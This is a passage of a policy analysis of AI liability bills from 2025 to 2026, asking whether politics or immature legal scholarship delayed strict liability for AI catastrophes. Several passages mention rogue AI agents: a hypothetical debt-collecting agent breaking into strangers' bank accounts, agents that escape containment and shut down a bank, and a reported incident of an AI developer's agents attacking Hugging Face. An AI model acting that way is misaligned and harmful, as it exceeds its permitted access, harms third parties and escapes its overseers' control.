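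SB 243 requires the operators of companion chatbots to take precautions against suicide, among other things. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In a single year, California's legislators created a right to sue over companion chatbots, where teenagers had already died and their parents could testify, but no new right for the victims of an AI catastrophe.

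### Strict liability in Rhode Island

The Rhode Island bill of 2025 is a cleaner test because it was almost entirely about liability. It would have made developers liable when a model injured someone who was not using it, if a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort or crime. Developers would not have been liable under this rule if the user had intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

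Suppose a shop tells an AI agent to collect unpaid debts, and the agent breaks into strangers' bank accounts to take the money. Under this rule, the strangers could recover their losses from the developer even if it had tested the agent carefully. The rule would not help the families of the patients killed in the hospital cyberattack, because the criminals using the chatbot wanted to shut down the network.

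The bill would apply to losses of any size, but it would not require insurance, so it would leave the judgment-proof problem unsolved. It did not pass in 2025. Rhode Island had a usable text on strict liability, but that was not enough to get the bill passed. However, Rhode Island is one small state, and most bills in any legislature fail for reasons that nobody records.

### Bills to protect developers

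If the political explanation is right, there should also be bills to reduce liability, and two appeared. In June 2025 Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, introduced the RISE Act. It would protect developers from lawsuits over errors made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve their clients, so a patient who received a wrong diagnosis would have to sue the doctor. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail, and they would still be liable for recklessness. The bill has little to do with catastrophe except in unusual cases, such as when an engineer relies on a model's faulty design for a dam.

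Illinois's SB 3444 would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms, including the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The protection would apply if the developer had published a safety plan and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

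Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) explains the reasoning behind such bargains. Companies that cannot be sued have less to fear from openness, so they may agree to audits and disclosures that prevent harm. Such a bargain would address the worry that liability discourages thorough testing. But the Illinois bill would have given up a great deal in return for a published plan, because a developer could publish a mediocre plan, follow it carelessly and still avoid liability.

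The threshold would also produce strange results. Suppose a careless but not reckless developer releases a model that kills 99 people, and courts award $10 million for each death. The families could recover $990 million, but they could recover nothing if the model killed one more person.

Illinois legislators did pass a different frontier AI bill in 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it resembles the laws of California and New York but also requires outside audits. Congress did not pass the RISE Act either, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. These failures suggest something like a stalemate, in which each side could block more measures than it could pass. They count against a simple version of the political explanation, in which technology companies get whatever they want.

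### A finished text in July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses thresholds close to those in Illinois but has the opposite effect. Developers would be strictly liable for an event that killed 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion of property damage. If an event killed 99 people and met none of the other thresholds, the victims' families would still have to prove negligence or find another existing claim.

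The bill goes much further than the institute's one-page recommendation of 2023. Any frontier developer that contributed to a model could owe the full damages, and could then recover shares from the others. A developer that published a model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt from this new liability, and developers could not use contracts to shift it onto them. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) explains that small companies often accept such contracts although they have little ability to test the models.

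Restricting strict liability to catastrophes does not fully meet Ramakrishnan's concern about useful products such as medical chatbots, because Tsalidis counts all the deaths that one developer's models cause over 12 months. A chatbot that gave medical advice to 100 million people could easily contribute to 100 deaths in a year while saving many more lives. Its developer would then be strictly liable for those deaths, even though the restriction seems to leave a chatbot's ordinary mistakes under negligence law.

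Once a company has used more than 10^26 operations in one training run, the bill covers any of its general-purpose models that could cause a catastrophe, including small ones. This partly addresses Newsom's objection to SB 1047, but the bill would still not cover a company that trained only small models.

The timing of this detailed bill on strict liability for AI catastrophes could support the explanation that the scholarship was immature. The bill appeared two and a half years after Weil's paper, so the real test of that explanation may have only just begun. Most state legislatures had finished their main business for the year by July, and their 2027 sessions will be the first good opportunity to introduce the bill. But the delay is hard to attribute to the difficulty of the work, since the bill is seven pages long and its central rule is the one courts have long applied to explosives.

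### Congress before the summer of 2026

Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products, settling a question that state courts have left open, and would create a federal right to sue over them. Victims, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general could bring cases.

The bill is less strict than its description suggests. According to the text on congress.wiki, a claim for defective design requires proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that strict liability is a separate ground. Companies that deploy AI could ask a court to drop them from a case if the developer was available and solvent. If a catastrophe bankrupted the developer, they could no longer do so, and victims might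 have somebody else to collect from.

The Act would also apply to harm that occurred before Congress passed it, if the victim sued afterwards. This could help families who have already lost someone, but it would not deter the original harm, because a developer cannot take more care in response to a law that does not yet exist.

The sponsors presented the bill as a child safety measure. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* compares AI to a defective toy car and recalls testimony from three parents whose children were harmed by chatbots. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, endorsed the bill. This fits the pattern in California, where organised support went to claims that lawyers could bring immediately. A general products liability rule would still cover some catastrophes, but the bill's progress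 would be weak evidence of whether senators wanted developers to pay for a pandemic.

In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Trump America AI Act. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and warranty claims that the draft would allow against developers. The draft covers financial harm as well as injury and property damage, so companies that lost money in a cyberattack would have a clearer claim than they do now. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", victims would not have to describe a safer alternative, which is one of the hardest things to prove about a language model.

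According to the National Law Review, the draft would also preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but a savings clause would preserve general law such as tort, including existing rights to sue. A state law written specifically to make frontier developers pay for catastrophes, like the institute's model bill, might be preempted.

Blackburn's draft shows that a Republican who supported the president could propose strict liability for AI. It is poor evidence of how popular strict liability was, because senators could have opposed the draft for its other provisions, which would repeal Section 230, ban companion chatbots for minors, restrict training on copyrighted works and make data centres pay for new power lines.

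In the House, by contrast, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would require large frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits twice a year. The federal attorney general and, in some cases, state attorneys general could seek penalties, but the main provisions on frontier AI would not give victims a right to sue developers. For three years, the draft would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but leave generally applicable laws in place. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that Massachusetts progressives criticised Trahan for agreeing to restrict the states.

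Obernolte and Trahan wrote 269 pages on AI, including detailed rules on catastrophic risk. They chose audits over liability, even though the proposals from Weil, Trout and Arnold were all at least two years old by then.

### After the incidents

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The same week, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revision of the frontier-model part of their June draft. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited the incident in the announcement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*.

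Prevention remained the bill's priority. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days in most cases and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would even create a new immunity. Nobody could sue a licensed auditor over a catastrophe from a model it had assessed, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Victims would have to prove the misconduct with clear and convincing evidence.

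The practical argument for this is that a small auditing firm could never pay for a catastrophe and might refuse the work if one mistake could ruin the firm. But auditors would lose less from a careless assessment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* also objected that the bill still preempted state safeguards.

In September, Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care for frontier developers, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The plan would require companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks. A duty of care normally implies liability for negligence, but the negotiators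 had published no text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue for a breach or only the government could enforce the duty.

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a more direct bill that would make companies liable for recklessly designed AI agents and users liable for deploying them recklessly. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley gave the examples of an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described the bill as upcoming, but *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported the same day that the senators had introduced it.

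A week after the hearing, Trahan released the draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers. It would also make developers strictly liable, meaning liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Four months earlier, in the spring, Trahan had been working on a bill with audits and preemption.

The three approaches would treat the same accident differently. Suppose a developer follows the best containment methods in the industry, but its agents find an unknown flaw, escape and shut down a bank for a week. If the bank sued, it would probably lose under a duty of care, because the developer had been careful. It would also lose under a recklessness rule, which requires worse conduct than ordinary negligence, but it could win under Trahan's rule.

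Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, describes Hawley and Murphy's test differently, as a failure to put reasonable limits on a model's ability to hack. That sounds like negligence, so much would depend on the final wording. Either version would address a gap in criminal law, because the main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, and it is hard to show that anyone intended what an agent did on its own.

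The Trump administration, meanwhile, used liability as an argument against new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, thought existing liability laws would work better than new regulation. Weil had predicted that liability would look moderate once stricter measures were under consideration. That roughly happened, but the administration wanted to rely on existing law rather than improve it.

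Weil disagreed that existing law was enough, telling Bloomberg that an AI agent could do things that would be crimes for a human and "no one could be liable under current law". At the end of October, Weil called for three changes to hold companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

Most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee were unenthusiastic. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, while Democrats concentrated on mandatory safety standards. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University urged Congress to adopt strict liability, but Hawley's own bill did not go that far. The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed a set of safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". Biden had used much the same instrument in July 2023, but by the time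 Trump did, liability proposals clearly existed.

### What else changed

Trahan left strict liability out of one draft in June and made it central to another in October, which is the best evidence that politics mattered. The basic legal ideas were the same in both months, but rogue agents had gone from a hypothetical danger to a subject of Senate hearings.

Even this comparison has a weakness, because the institute's model bill appeared in the same month as the incident, and Trahan's staff could have drawn on its text. Trahan had other reasons to act, since progressives at home had complained that the June draft was too generous to the industry, and midterm elections were a month away. A legislator can release a draft before an election to show concern about a problem without expecting a vote on it.

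The timing of other bills is just as easy to misread. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), so the incident cannot have been the reason for writing it. He introduced the bill on the day of the disclosure and cited the incident in presenting it. The FRONTIER Act also began before the public knew about the attack.

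The federal government also became more hostile to regulation in general as the liability proposals matured. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, opposed most new AI regulation, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Had the proposals been ready in 2023, they would have faced a president more open to regulation, but also a Congress with each party controlling one chamber. Republicans controlled both chambers from January 2025.

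Preemption also makes the record harder to interpret, because a liability bill can fail without anyone having rejected liability. A senator might have voted against a federal bill with strict liability to protect stronger state laws, and a state legislator might drop a good bill because they expected Congress to override it soon.

It is also hard to tell whether an idea was rejected or had too little time. Liability bills did badly in Congress, but so did nearly all other AI bills. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers dozens of federal AI bills, and by 3 August 2026 it listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act against sexual images published without consent.

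For strict liability, the political explanation still fits the record better. Several legislators had usable texts before the summer of 2026, but none got one enacted. Opponents of SB 1047 attacked even its milder negligence rule, and California dropped that rule when it tried again. Congressional interest grew sharply within three months of a public incident. Immature scholarship may have delayed liability somewhat, but no strict liability bill clearly failed because its sponsor did not know how to write it.

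### Insurance and near misses

No jurisdiction appears to have enacted compulsory insurance for frontier AI developers or punitive damages for near misses, although both had been proposed. In November 2024, the Institute for Law & AI recommended insurance requirements for some uses of AI and wider punitive damages for catastrophic, uninsurable risks. SB 53 includes neither measure. The institute's model bill also omits both, although the institute was free to include them.

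Legislators do require insurance for AI when they understand the danger. California makes companies that test driverless cars on public roads show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. Car crashes are familiar, and $5 million is a plausible cost for a bad one. Nobody can give a comparable figure for a frontier model, and insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their existing policies. The difficulty of the problem probably did more to keep legislators from requiring insurance for frontier models than to keep them from imposing strict liability.

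The record provides even less evidence about damages for near misses. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* relied on legislators rather than judges to authorize them, but none of the bills in the table would let a jury make a developer pay for a catastrophe that did not happen. No one seems to have asked politicians to vote on the idea, so they have not defeated it.
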